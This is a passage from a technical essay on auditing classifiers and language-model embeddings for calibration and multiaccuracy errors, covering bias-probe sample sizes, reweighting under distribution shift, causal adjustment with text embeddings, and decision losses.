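| English, delivery | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| French, bill | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction is 0.2 too high when a and b agree and 0.2 too low when they differ. The last two columns average zero, so every linear correlation is zero. In the notation above, ℓ = 0 and q = −0.2ab. The predictor is also calibrated, and because it has only one output level, it is multicalibrated for the same functions. Even so, using the true rates would lower the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21. A third coordinate equal to ab would reveal the error, because its average product with the residual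 is −0.2.

This exact cancellation depends on the mix of messages. Suppose 70% of the messages about bills and 70% of those about deliveries are in English. The average of a is then 0.4, and the average product of the residual with b becomes −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08. The audit now finds that predictions for messages about bills are too high, which is true on average but not for the French ones.

The linear part, ℓ = −0.08b, accounts for only 16% of the mean squared value of e. Adding it to the predictions lowers the overall squared error. It reduces the error on English messages from 0.2 to 0.12 but increases the error on French messages, the smaller group, from 0.2 to 0.28.

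### The hypothesis changes with the features

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which it rejects only if the data contradict it strongly enough. In an audit, the features determine that hypothesis. Dey and colleagues demonstrated this in their simulated audits, where each question had one of two confidence levels and belonged to one of two groups. Besides the ridge auditor, they ran three tests with fixed features, using the same formula for all four. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 runs with 500 questions in which each test reported a fault:

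| Features | Null hypothesis | No error | Group error | Distorted confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and group combined | mean residual is zero in all four combinations | 5 | 44 | 56 | 84 |
| Level only | mean residual is zero at each level | 5 | 5 | 68 | 70 |
| Group only | residual is uncorrelated with the group | 5 | 65 | 5 | 66 |
| One function learned by ridge regression | residual is uncorrelated with that function | 5 | 47 | 61 | 88 |

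The group error made the confidence 5 points too low in one group and 5 points too high in the other. The distortion lowered confidences of 0.35 to about 0.29 and raised confidences of 0.65 to about 0.71.

The level-only test missed the group error because the two groups' errors cancelled at each level, so its null hypothesis was true. The group-only test's null hypothesis was also true when only the confidence was distorted. More data would not have helped either test detect these errors.

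The narrower tests were better at detecting the errors they were designed for. The group-only test detected the group error in 65% of runs and the combined test in 44%, because the combined test also has to allow for chance variation in averages that are irrelevant to this error. An auditor who knows which error to look for should therefore use few features, although the test will then miss all other errors.

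None of the 37 configurations in the study contained a group error whose sign also depended on the confidence level. Such an error would work like the complaint example, with confidence level in place of language. The level-only and group-only tests would therefore both miss it at any sample size, while the combined test could detect it.

### Auditing a classifier with its own embedding

For a logistic regression with s = w·h(x) + b and p = σ(s), the derivative of one text's loss with respect to s is p − y, and the derivative of s with respect to w is h(x). At a minimum without a penalty, the total derivative is zero, so

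Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) h(xᵢ) = 0 and Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Divided by n, the first sum is exactly m̂, the vector from which a linear audit works. Auditing such a classifier with its own embedding and training data will therefore find nothing, whatever its errors are. (If a flat boundary separates the two labels perfectly, the loss has no minimum, but the residuals shrink towards zero as the weights grow.)

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how wrong the predictions can still be. The only feature, x, is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for negative cases and between −1 and 3 for positive ones, and the two labels are equally common. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that.

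The best logistic regression is approximately σ(1.45x). Between −1 and 1, where half of all cases lie, its predictions rise from 0.19 to 0.81, although the true probability stays at 0.5. On average, its predictions are off by about 12 percentage points, but the residual is uncorrelated with x, so a linear audit on x finds no error. A calibration check would reveal the error because predictions between 0.5 and 0.81 average about 0.67, while only half of those cases are positive.

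Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, study predictors that pass both checks, a property they call calibrated multiaccuracy. They prove that such a predictor does at least about as well as any model in a family that includes linear and logistic regression on the same features, when both are judged by the loss that model is trained to minimize. The complaint predictor, which always outputs 0.5, has this property. No linear or logistic regression on a and b can beat it, but it doesn't give the company the four true rates it needs.

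With the ridge penalty λ‖w‖², the average m̂ of (y − p)h(x) on the training data equals 2λw instead of zero. If λ = 0.01 and w has length 2, then m̂ has length 0.04. Since m̂ points in the direction of w, the residual tends to rise with the score. The audit then detects an error caused by the penalty, which keeps predictions too close to the average. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, every coordinate of m̂ has absolute value at most λ. Gopalan and colleagues use this bound to obtain multiaccurate predictors from ordinary regression software.

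An audit can find more errors on texts that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier with thousands of weights and few training texts usually gives predictions that are too extreme on new texts, so its residual on those texts tends to fall as its score rises. An audit can detect this pattern with the classifier's own embedding, but the pattern comes from overfitting, not from a property of the texts that the classifier failed to use.

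### Fine-tuned networks and next-token errors

The same holds for the final embedding of a network that is fine-tuned, with no penalty, until every gradient is zero, because the derivative of the loss with respect to w has the same form.

There is also one condition for each weight θₖ inside the network:

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) w·∂h(xᵢ)/∂θₖ = 0

For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes about 8 billion conditions, but none involves the embedding from before fine-tuning. A network of this size can also fit every label in a small training set. The residuals are then close to zero, and their correlations give no information about new texts.

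The same derivation works for next-token prediction. For a token a, the residual is 1 − p(a | x) if a comes next and −p(a | x) if it does not. Setting the gradient for that token's output row to zero gives

Σ (1[next token is a] − p(a | x)) h(x) = 0

where the sum runs over all positions in the training text, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Llama 3.1 8B would satisfy about 525 million such equations, one for each number in its output matrix. On text like its training data, a linear function of the last-layer embedding should then be useless for predicting when the model gives the word "not" too little probability. The equations don't cover the average residual itself unless some weighted sum of the embedding is constant, because the output layer has no constant term.

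These results also don't cover whether a whole answer is correct, because correctness is not a next-token residual. An audit can therefore find faults in a chatbot's stated confidence by using the chatbot's own last-layer embedding.

Real models satisfy these equations only approximately. Training stops at a planned point, not when all gradients are zero, and an audit can find whatever gradient remains in the output layer. Penalties on large weights have the effect described above.

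Some models also use the same matrix to look up input tokens and score output tokens, which is called weight tying. Training then sets the sum of the input and output gradients to zero, so the output gradient alone need not be zero. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports experiments in which the output gradients were much stronger than the input gradients early in training. This makes a large departure from the equations less likely, but it isn't direct evidence about the end of training.

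Distribution shift can matter more than any of this. Suppose the company fits a logistic regression on a and b to equal numbers of all four kinds of message. The regression predicts 0.5 for every message and satisfies the first-order condition exactly. If 70% of next month's messages are in English, the average product of the residual with b changes from 0 to −0.08, even though the four true rates, the predictor and the embedding stay the same. A linear audit of next month's messages would therefore detect an error that it would miss on the training data.

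### Errors that training has already removed

Every audit of this kind is a search for a way to lower the loss. Suppose a function c(x) takes values between −1 and 1, and its product with the residual averages β. Adding βc(x) to the prediction changes the squared error by −2β² + β²E[c(x)²], a reduction of at least β². If training has already found all such improvements within a class of functions, an audit that uses the same class will detect no errors.

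A linear audit can also miss an improvement that depends only on the prediction. Błasiok and colleagues call a predictor locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of its outputs, from a certain family of smooth functions, lowers the expected loss by much. This differs from having zero gradients. The logistic regression σ(1.45x) has zero gradients, but replacing every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5 would lower its loss.

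A model is nearly calibrated if simple adjustments to its predictions can barely reduce its loss, and the converse also holds. For squared error, let g be the largest reduction available from adding a function of the prediction whose slope is at most 1. Let s, a measure of calibration error, be the largest average product of the residual and such a function, with the function's values limited to between −1 and 1. Then s² ≤ g, so if adjustment can lower the squared error by no more than 0.0001, s is at most 0.01. This may explain why well-trained deep networks are often calibrated, since a few more layers could make any simple adjustment and training would already have found it.

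A companion paper, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), extends this argument to audits by small neural networks. If a network with k nodes can detect an error in a larger network, attaching the small network to the larger one lowers the loss. The lowest achievable loss is between 0 and 1, so it can drop by more than α only a limited number of times as networks grow.

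The paper concludes that a network with the lowest possible squared error for its size has an average product of at most √α with any auditor of k nodes, except at no more than (k + 2)/α network sizes. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 and there are at most 100,200 exceptions. Tightening the limit to 0.01 raises the maximum number of exceptions to about 10 million. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network on the whole population, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained by gradient descent on a finite sample.

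In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply local loss optimality to whole answers. They sample 50 answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and similar answers make up 35 of the 50, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other confidence level.

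They prove that this is equivalent to local loss optimality for one kind of change, in which the model raises or lowers the probability of every wording of its most common answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence. To make such a change, the model has to know, before it writes the first word, roughly how confident it will be. They then assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Strictly, this assumption has to hold on each set of test questions separately, not just on the pretraining data as a whole.

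The theory predicts that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models trained further with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. It also doesn't cover models that reason step by step, because they often can't predict their final answer in advance.

Results largely agreed across more than 650 experiments, which tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when answering directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example responses stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences made it clearly miscalibrated.

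Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy. Qwen 2.5 models were better calibrated on grade-school mathematics when a small LoRA adapter could learn to predict the distribution of the model's own answers.

An audit that uses only this confidence should therefore find few errors in a base model and more after preference training. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about a particular group of questions, like the system that confuses minutes with hours. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument might extend to calibration within such groups, because a model that can recognise conversion questions could easily learn to lower its confidence on them. Their experiments did not test this, since they measured average calibration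 on each dataset.

### Errors in too few texts

So far we have assumed a sample large enough to estimate every average. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ask what happens when only a few texts carry any evidence. They study probes for demographic information in a model's embeddings, but the arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no label, including whether a prediction was too high or too low.

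In their model, a share α of the texts contains a marker, such as "man" or "woman", and they call α the purity. The embeddings of marked texts form two clusters with the same spread, one for each label. The distance s between their centres is measured in standard deviations. The other texts are neutral, with embeddings centred halfway between the two clusters whatever their label. The highest possible AUC is then

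AUC(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula follows from drawing one positive and one negative text at random. Both are marked with probability α², and their centres are then s apart. Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α), which halves the distance. If neither is marked, the ranking is a coin toss.

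When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula simplifies to

AUC(α) = 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2

At α = 0.3 the limit is 0.755, however far apart the clusters are. Under these assumptions the limit also applies to nonlinear classifiers, because the neutral texts contain no information about the label.

Hai and Li tested the law on BERT, Qwen 2.5 7B and four sizes of GPT-2. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 pairs of sentences (680 sentences) that differed only in the marker. They added 680 neutral sentences with the same contexts but words such as "person", and labelled these at random. The probes were logistic regressions on the average of the token vectors in the middle layer.

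With a marker in every sentence, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 model-attribute pairs. The separation s ranged from 8 to 40, so the AUC did not reflect large differences between models. With markers in 30% of 300 sentences, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the gap below 0.755 to estimating the weights from a small sample. Across nine values of α, the law's predictions had a median error of 0.015, with no parameters fitted to those results.

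The supposedly neutral sentences carried more gender information than they do in the model. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences separated typically male from typically female occupations in the neutral ones, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. This did not affect the main results because the labels were random. In real data, where labels may follow stereotypes, counting markers would understate the evidence in the texts.

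### How many texts an audit needs

The detection threshold comes from comparing this AUC with its chance variation. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on n₊ positive and n₋ negative held-out texts has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 n₊n₋)]

With 150 texts of each label, σ₀ is 0.0334. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate requires an AUC at least 1.645σ₀ above 0.5. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true AUC must be another 0.842σ₀ higher, or about 0.083 above 0.5 in total. With strong separation, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by α(2 − α)/2, and setting this equal to 0.083 gives α = 0.087. About 9% of the texts, or 26 out of 300, must therefore carry the marker for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

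The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. Its last column is for a cross-validated AUC. In simulations without real signal, Hai and Li found that the spread of this AUC was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, so they multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to be safe.

| Texts | Share that must be marked (%) | Marked texts | Share with cross-validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7 | 16 | 22.8 |
| 300 | 8.7 | 26 | 12.4 |
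| 1,000 | 4.7 | 47 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 145 | 2.0 |

For a marker in one text out of a thousand, the test would need about 2 million labelled texts.

Hai and Li also give a shortcut, α ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n), where z₁ + z₂ = 2.49 for the error rates used here. It is meant for weakly separated markers and is far too optimistic for strongly separated ones. With s = 10 and 300 texts, it gives about 3%. Their figure of 5–6% for strong separation and the same number of texts is closer to the correct value, but at that purity the test would detect the signal only half the time.

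They overstate the limit when they call purities below the threshold undetectable by any audit. The threshold applies only to tests based on the AUC, which averages over all pairs of texts, most of them neutral. If a probe already has good weights and s is large, the marked texts have extreme scores and are easy to pick out. Five such texts would all fall on the correct side by chance only once in 32 times. A sample of 300 texts has an 80% chance of containing at least five if α is just over 2%. An auditor looking for rare errors should therefore check the texts with the most extreme scores separately. Finding good weights is harder, because the training sample also contains few marked texts.

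### No error found, or too little data

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found an error large enough to matter. Hai and Li recommend deciding in advance how large an error must be to matter, calculating how many texts are needed to detect an error of that size, and calling a negative result from a smaller sample "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

Ruling out an error takes more data than detecting one. Dey and colleagues give a bound for features whose vectors have length at most 1. With 95% confidence,

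‖m‖ ≤ ‖m̂‖ + 3.45/√n

where n is the number of independent questions. The group error of 5 points in their simulations corresponds to ‖m‖ = 0.025 for the combined features, and their test detected it 98% of the time with 2,000 questions. Yet with 2,000 questions the bound can't go below 0.077, even if m̂ happens to be exactly zero. Getting it down to 0.025 would take at least 19,000 questions. The bound is conservative, so a sharper method might need fewer. It also covers only the chosen features. The complaint predictor has ‖m‖ = 0 and would pass with any number of messages.

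In one set of tests on real language models, Dey and colleagues ran 1,440 audits, each with 75 to 100 questions, and found no groups of answers with faulty confidence scores after recalibration. In their simulations with 100 questions, the combined test detected a 10-point group error only 36% of the time and a 20-point error 95% of the time. The audits and simulations used different procedures, so the comparison is rough, but samples of this size can probably rule out only very large errors.

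## When can an estimate rest on a linear audit or a linear adjustment?

An average of predictions can be accurate even when individual predictions are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. Suppose the company with the complaint predictor expands to a new region and wants to know what share of the messages there are complaints. It has messages from the region but no labels, so an analyst averages the predictions f(x). Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of messages.

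### The bias is a weighted residual

Let S be the source population, where the auditor had labels, and T the target population, with densities p_S(x) and p_T(x). Assume that the average outcome for a given text x is the same in both, and that every kind of text in T also occurs in S. The true average in T minus the estimate is then

E_T[y − f(x)] = E_S[ρ(x)(y − f(x))], where ρ(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)

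This holds because multiplying the source density by the density ratio ρ gives the target density. The right-hand side is the kind of average an audit computes, with ρ as the test function.

If the density ratio is linear in the embedding, so that ρ(x) = w·h(x) + b, a linear audit can bound the bias. Suppose the audit shows that the average product of the residual with any linear function v·h(x) + c is at most α when (v, c) has length 1. Then the bias is at most α times the length of (w, b). This bound holds for every target with a linear density ratio, including targets nobody considered during the audit. But a large shift needs large weights, which loosen the bound. With α = 0.025 and a length of 4, the bias could be as high as 0.1.

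If ρ isn't linear, fit it by least squares on the embedding in S and write ρ = ℓ_ρ + q_ρ, just as the expected residual splits into ℓ + q. Each remainder averages zero and is uncorrelated with every linear function, so the cross terms vanish:

bias = E_S[ℓ_ρ(x)ℓ(x)] + E_S[q_ρ(x)q(x)]

The audit bounds only the term with ℓ_ρ and ℓ. The term with q_ρ and q is zero if either the density ratio or the expected residual is linear in the embedding. Otherwise it can be as large as √(E_S[q_ρ²]·E_S[q²]).

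The complaint predictor has ℓ = 0 and q = −0.2ab, so it passes the audit perfectly and any bias comes from the remainders. Each of the four kinds of message makes up 25% of the source. The table gives their percentage shares in four possible targets, and the estimate is 0.5 for each one.

| Target | English, bill | French, delivery | English, delivery | French, bill | ρ | True rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
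| 70% English | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 1 + 0.4a | 0.500 | 0 |
| 70% English, 70% bills | 49 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 1 + 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.16ab | 0.468 | −0.032 |
| Bills only, 70% English | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1 + 0.4a + b + 0.4ab | 0.420 | −0.080 |
| Bills mostly English, deliveries mostly French | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 1 + 0.8ab | 0.340 | −0.160 |

The bias is −0.2 times the coefficient of ab in ρ. It is largest in the bottom row, even though a and b both average zero there, as they do in the source. So an analyst who compared the average embeddings of the two populations would see no shift.

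With real embeddings, ρ is rarely exactly linear, because a density ratio can't be negative and most linear functions are negative somewhere. The usual model for ρ is the exponential of a linear function, the form implied by logistic regression trained to tell target texts from source texts. This is close to linear when the shift is small. Suppose the embeddings in S are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, and those in T are the same except for a shift of δ along one direction. The linear part then explains δ²/(exp(δ²) − 1) of the variance of ρ, which is 88% for δ = 0.5, 58% for δ = 1 and 7% for δ = 2. If q has a typical size of 0.1, the remainders can add a bias of at most 0.02, 0.08 and 0.70 for these three shifts, and a limit of 0.70 is nearly useless when the estimate is a probability.

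### One predictor for many populations

Statisticians often handle such shifts by estimating ρ and using it to reweight the labelled cases. They fit a propensity score e(x), which here is the probability that a case comes from the source when the two populations are pooled in equal numbers, and set ρ = (1 − e)/e. Every target needs a new propensity model, which must be correctly specified, and the weights can be highly unstable where e(x) is close to zero, as *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* points out.

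Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, propose fitting a single predictor on source data and averaging its predictions over any target. They require the predictor to be multiaccurate, with tolerance α, for the ratios (1 − σ)/σ of every propensity model σ in some class. (They call this multicalibration, but note in a footnote that it is the weaker property.) Let Δ be the average gap, in the source, between a model's ratio and the true one. Replacing the true ratio with the model's changes the average prediction by at most Δ, because predictions lie between 0 and 1. Replacing predictions with outcomes then changes the weighted average by at most α. So for every target, the predictor's estimate is within α + Δ of the estimate from reweighting with that model.

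They tested this on two American health surveys, with 20,050 adults in the source and 19,738 in the target. They used age, sex, income, smoking and other survey answers, instead of an embedding, to estimate the share of people who died within 15 years. They made the predictions with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and then corrected it by repeated ridge-regression audits on source data. The table gives the true rate in per cent and each method's error in percentage points.

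| Group | True rate | Source average | Reweighting | Reweighting by group | Forest | Forest after audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | – | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −3.52 | −1.99 |
| Age 75 and over | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
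| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.91 | 1.55 |

The audits reduced the forest's error overall and in 11 of the study's 12 groups, but error rose fourfold for people aged 75 and over. The audited forest also beat reweighting by group in 7 of the 12 groups, although it never used target data in training. Small groups with low rates remained difficult to estimate. For people aged 18 to 24, the audited forest's estimate was still almost double the true rate.

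A second experiment used surveys from the Pew Research Center to estimate how many people voted in 2014. Kim, Kern and colleagues fitted a propensity score between an online sample and a higher-quality reference sample, then created artificial targets by raising the odds to increasing powers. When the score came from a logistic regression, the forest audited by ridge regression had a low error, comparable to that of reweighting, and reasonable variance. A forest audited by decision trees had considerable errors on these shifts but did well when a decision tree generated them.

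The audit's function class therefore has to suit the shift. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the ridge audits, because a logistic propensity score gives exponential ratios and ridge regression searches only linear functions. The ridge audits may have worked because the forest had already captured most of the nonlinear part of the outcome, leaving a small q.

If the target is known in advance, an analyst can estimate and correct the bias by adding the average of ρ(x)(y − f(x)) over labelled source cases to the estimate. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) studies such estimates and addresses the bias that regularisation and model selection introduce into the regression.

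### Adjusting for what a text says

Estimating a causal effect from observational data raises the same problem. In *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2020) ask whether including a theorem makes a conference more likely to accept a paper. Papers on technical subjects need theorems and may also have different acceptance rates, so the subject may be a confounder, meaning that it influences both the treatment (including a theorem) and the outcome. The data don't list the subject, but the abstract indicates it, so an analyst can try to adjust for the abstract's embedding.

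An analyst who wants to know what the acceptance rate would be if every paper had a theorem has outcomes only for papers that do have one. Those papers are the source, and all papers are the target. The density ratio is P(t = 1)/m(x), where t is 1 for papers with a theorem and m(x), again called the propensity score, is the probability that a paper has a theorem given its text x. The assumption that outcomes for a given text are the same in both populations now means that the text captures every confounder, which no audit of the available data can verify.

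One option is to average ty/m(x) over all papers, the inverse-propensity formula in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Double machine learning adds an outcome model g(t, x), which predicts the outcome with and without treatment. Its estimate of the average outcome under treatment is the average of

g(1, x) + t(y − g(1, x))/m(x)

The second term corrects the predictions with reweighted residuals. A similar expression for no treatment uses g(0, x) and 1 − m(x). The estimated effect is the difference between the averages of the two expressions. To limit overfitting, the analyst fits both models on one part of the data, applies them to the other, and swaps the parts.

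With fitted models ĝ and m̂, the bias in the average under treatment is

E[(ĝ(1, x) − g(1, x))·(m̂(x) − m(x))/m̂(x)]

Since the two errors are multiplied, one correct model is enough. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n, the rate of ordinary sampling error, and the usual confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

If the treatment and outcome models are both linear in the embedding but the true relationships aren't, neither model's error shrinks to zero. In the film-review example, let the only coordinates be wording a and sincerity b, with ab as the reviewer's verdict. A website promotes a review with probability 0.8 if the reviewer liked the film and 0.2 otherwise. Promotion raises the review's score among readers by 1 point, but readers prefer hostile verdicts, so the score is y = t − ab, where t is 1 if the review is promoted and 0 otherwise.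 A linear or logistic treatment model gives every review a 0.5 probability of promotion. The linear outcome models predict a score of 0.4 for every promoted review and 0.6 for every other one. The estimated effect is therefore −0.2, but the true effect is +1.

The analyst would get the same estimate without any adjustment. More reviews would only narrow the confidence interval around −0.2, even though a and b together determine the confounder completely.

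Veitch and colleagues prove that an embedding is sufficient for adjustment if it preserves the text's information about either the treatment or the outcome. It can drop information relevant to only one of the two. But a linear model may be unable to use what the embedding preserves, as with the film reviews.

The paper tests several methods on real texts with simulated outcomes, so the true effect is known. On Reddit comments, the true effect was 1.00 and the unadjusted estimate was 1.24. Regressions on fixed BERT embeddings gave −15.0 and −14.1, depending on the formula. A version of BERT fine-tuned to predict the treatment and the outcome gave 1.07 and 1.15. On computer-science papers, where the true effect was 0.06, fixed embeddings gave −0.25 and −0.28, and the fine-tuned model gave 0.07 and 0.09.

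An estimate of −15 is much worse than no adjustment, so missing information alone can't explain it. The frozen embeddings were sums over all tokens, so their size grew with the length of the text, which may have made the regressions unstable. The result is therefore weak evidence against frozen embeddings in general. Using the fine-tuned model to adjust the real acceptance decisions reduced the apparent effect of a theorem from 21 percentage points to between 16 and 18.

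### Why sparse models suit embeddings poorly

Later work had more success with frozen embeddings. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, start from the fact that an embedding's axes are largely arbitrary. If an invertible matrix Q transforms the embedding, the next layer's weights can undo the change and keep the network's output the same.

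Two common assumptions for high-dimensional data, sparsity and additivity, depend on the choice of axes. Sparsity means that only a few coordinates matter, and additivity means that the function is a sum of functions of single coordinates. If the outcome depends only on h₁ and the first two axes are rotated by 45 degrees, h₁ becomes (k₁ + k₂)/√2, so the outcome depends on both new coordinates. An outcome of h₁² becomes (k₁ + k₂)²/2, which contains the product k₁k₂ and is no longer additive. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every change of axes Q destroys both properties. The axes that training produces may not be random, so a particular model could still have a sparse solution, but an analyst has no good reason to assume one.

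The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and relies on sparsity, so it depends on the choice of axes. Random forests also depend on the axes because they split on one coordinate at a time. Plain linear regression doesn't depend on them, and neither does logistic regression with a ridge penalty if Q only rotates or reflects.

The paper proposes assuming instead that embeddings lie close to a curved surface of low dimension. The dimension of this surface, called the intrinsic dimension, doesn't change under Q. The paper estimates it at about 12 for 1,024-dimensional embeddings of chest X-rays. At the standard convergence rates, an error of n^(−1/4) requires a function with at least half as many continuous derivatives as there are dimensions. That is 512 derivatives for the full space and 6 for the surface.

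Even 6 may be an unrealistic requirement, and the surface may have more dimensions for text or other images. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that the function is built in steps, each depending smoothly on only a few inputs. They prove that suitable neural networks can then learn the function at a rate set by the hardest step, and that double machine learning with these networks gives valid confidence intervals if the steps are smooth enough.

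One experiment used simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on whether a film review was positive, with a true effect of 2. Using frozen BERT embeddings, double machine learning with plain linear models gave unbiased estimates and reliable confidence intervals in five simulations. The lasso and random forests gave strongly biased estimates. Linear outcome models without a treatment model were also biased, so a linear outcome model was not enough on its own. Results were similar on X-rays, where linear models on frozen features gave unbiased estimates with only 500 images, while image networks trained from scratch did not.

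A linear probe can plausibly read sentiment and pneumonia from these embeddings. For a harder test, the researchers compressed the embeddings to five numbers with a nonlinear network and used those numbers to determine treatment and outcome. Double machine learning with a neural network for the outcome was the only method with both little bias and reliable intervals, even though its treatment model was still a logistic regression. But the researchers compared it with random forests, not linear outcome models, so the experiment doesn't show that linear adjustment would fail.

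When treatment and outcome depended on the product of all 1,024 coordinates, every method was biased. A flexible outcome model helps only if the function has structure that the model can learn from the available data.

### Decisions under many losses

People also use predictions to choose actions, and the loss ℓ(y, t) from taking action t when the outcome is y may differ between users. A user who trusts f can choose the action that would minimise the expected loss if f(x) were the true probability. Gopalan and colleagues ask when this rule does nearly as well as a competitor c(x) fitted to that particular loss.

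Imagine a world in which every f(x) is correct. The user's rule would then be the best possible one. Moving from that world to the real one changes the expected loss of action t by

(E[y | x] − f(x))·(ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t))

Under the user's rule, t depends only on f(x), so calibration keeps the average change close to zero. For the competitor, t = c(x), so the residual must be nearly uncorrelated with ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)). For the losses used to fit linear and logistic regression, written in terms of the score before any logistic function is applied, this difference is −c(x), so multiaccuracy for linear functions is enough.

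The user's loss exceeds that of the best competitor by at most α₁ + Bα₂. Here α₁ bounds the average change under the user's rule, α₂ is the multiaccuracy tolerance, and the competitors are weighted sums of the audited functions whose absolute weights add up to at most B. For logistic loss, the user also has to avoid infinite scores when f(x) is 0 or 1.

The guarantee doesn't extend to every loss. Suppose the company must decide whether each message is a complaint, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss. The complaint predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate, but any decision based only on its constant prediction of 0.5 is wrong half the time. A threshold on a linear function of the same embedding does better. It treats a message as a complaint if a + b is below 1, which includes every message except English ones about bills. This rule is wrong for 70% of French messages about deliveries and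 30% of the other three kinds, or 40% overall.

For this loss, ℓ(1, c(x)) − ℓ(0, c(x)) jumps at the threshold instead of changing linearly. To guarantee good decisions against all such rules, the predictor would have to be multiaccurate for every half-space (the region on one side of a flat boundary). The requirement is easier to meet if the competitors are a fixed set of yes-or-no rules. A predictor that is calibrated and multiaccurate for those rules, both with tolerance α, comes within 4α of the best of them for any loss where |ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t)| is at most 1.

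Producing such a predictor takes more than recalibrating a linear probe's output. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features and true rates of 0 for (0, 0), 0.5 for (0, 1), 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). No increasing function of a weighted sum of these features can be both calibrated and multiaccurate, even with a tolerance just below 0.1. Their algorithm alternates between correcting the predictor with an auditing function and recalibrating it. Each step lowers the squared error, apart from small rounding effects. If the average product of each auditing function and the residual is at least σ, the number of calls to the auditor grows like 1/σ². The best bound they cite for full multicalibration grows like 1/(α²σ⁴), which is 10,000 times as large for α = σ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

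They tried a simple version on artificial clusters of points. The table gives the average losses for two clusters per label in two dimensions:

| Method | Squared | Absolute | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear model for each loss | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| Calibrated and multiaccurate predictor | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.65 | 0.635 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.61 | 1.22 |

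The calibrated predictor did slightly better than the specialised linear models on two losses and slightly worse on the other two. Ordinary regression had about twice the logistic loss of either. In ten dimensions, with four clusters per label, the calibrated predictor had a logistic loss of 0.22, compared with 0.57 for the best linear model. The calibrated predictor combined several linear functions and recalibrated between them, so it could separate clusters that a single linear function can't.

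## Would another layer or a richer class of functions detect more?

The complaint predictor passes any linear audit on the coordinates a and b, although its expected residual is −0.2ab. An auditor could find the error by using another layer, where the network may already have computed ab, or by multiplying a and b within the audit. With a real model, the auditor doesn't know in advance which layer has the missing feature or which of several million products to try.

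### Why the last layer is often a poor choice

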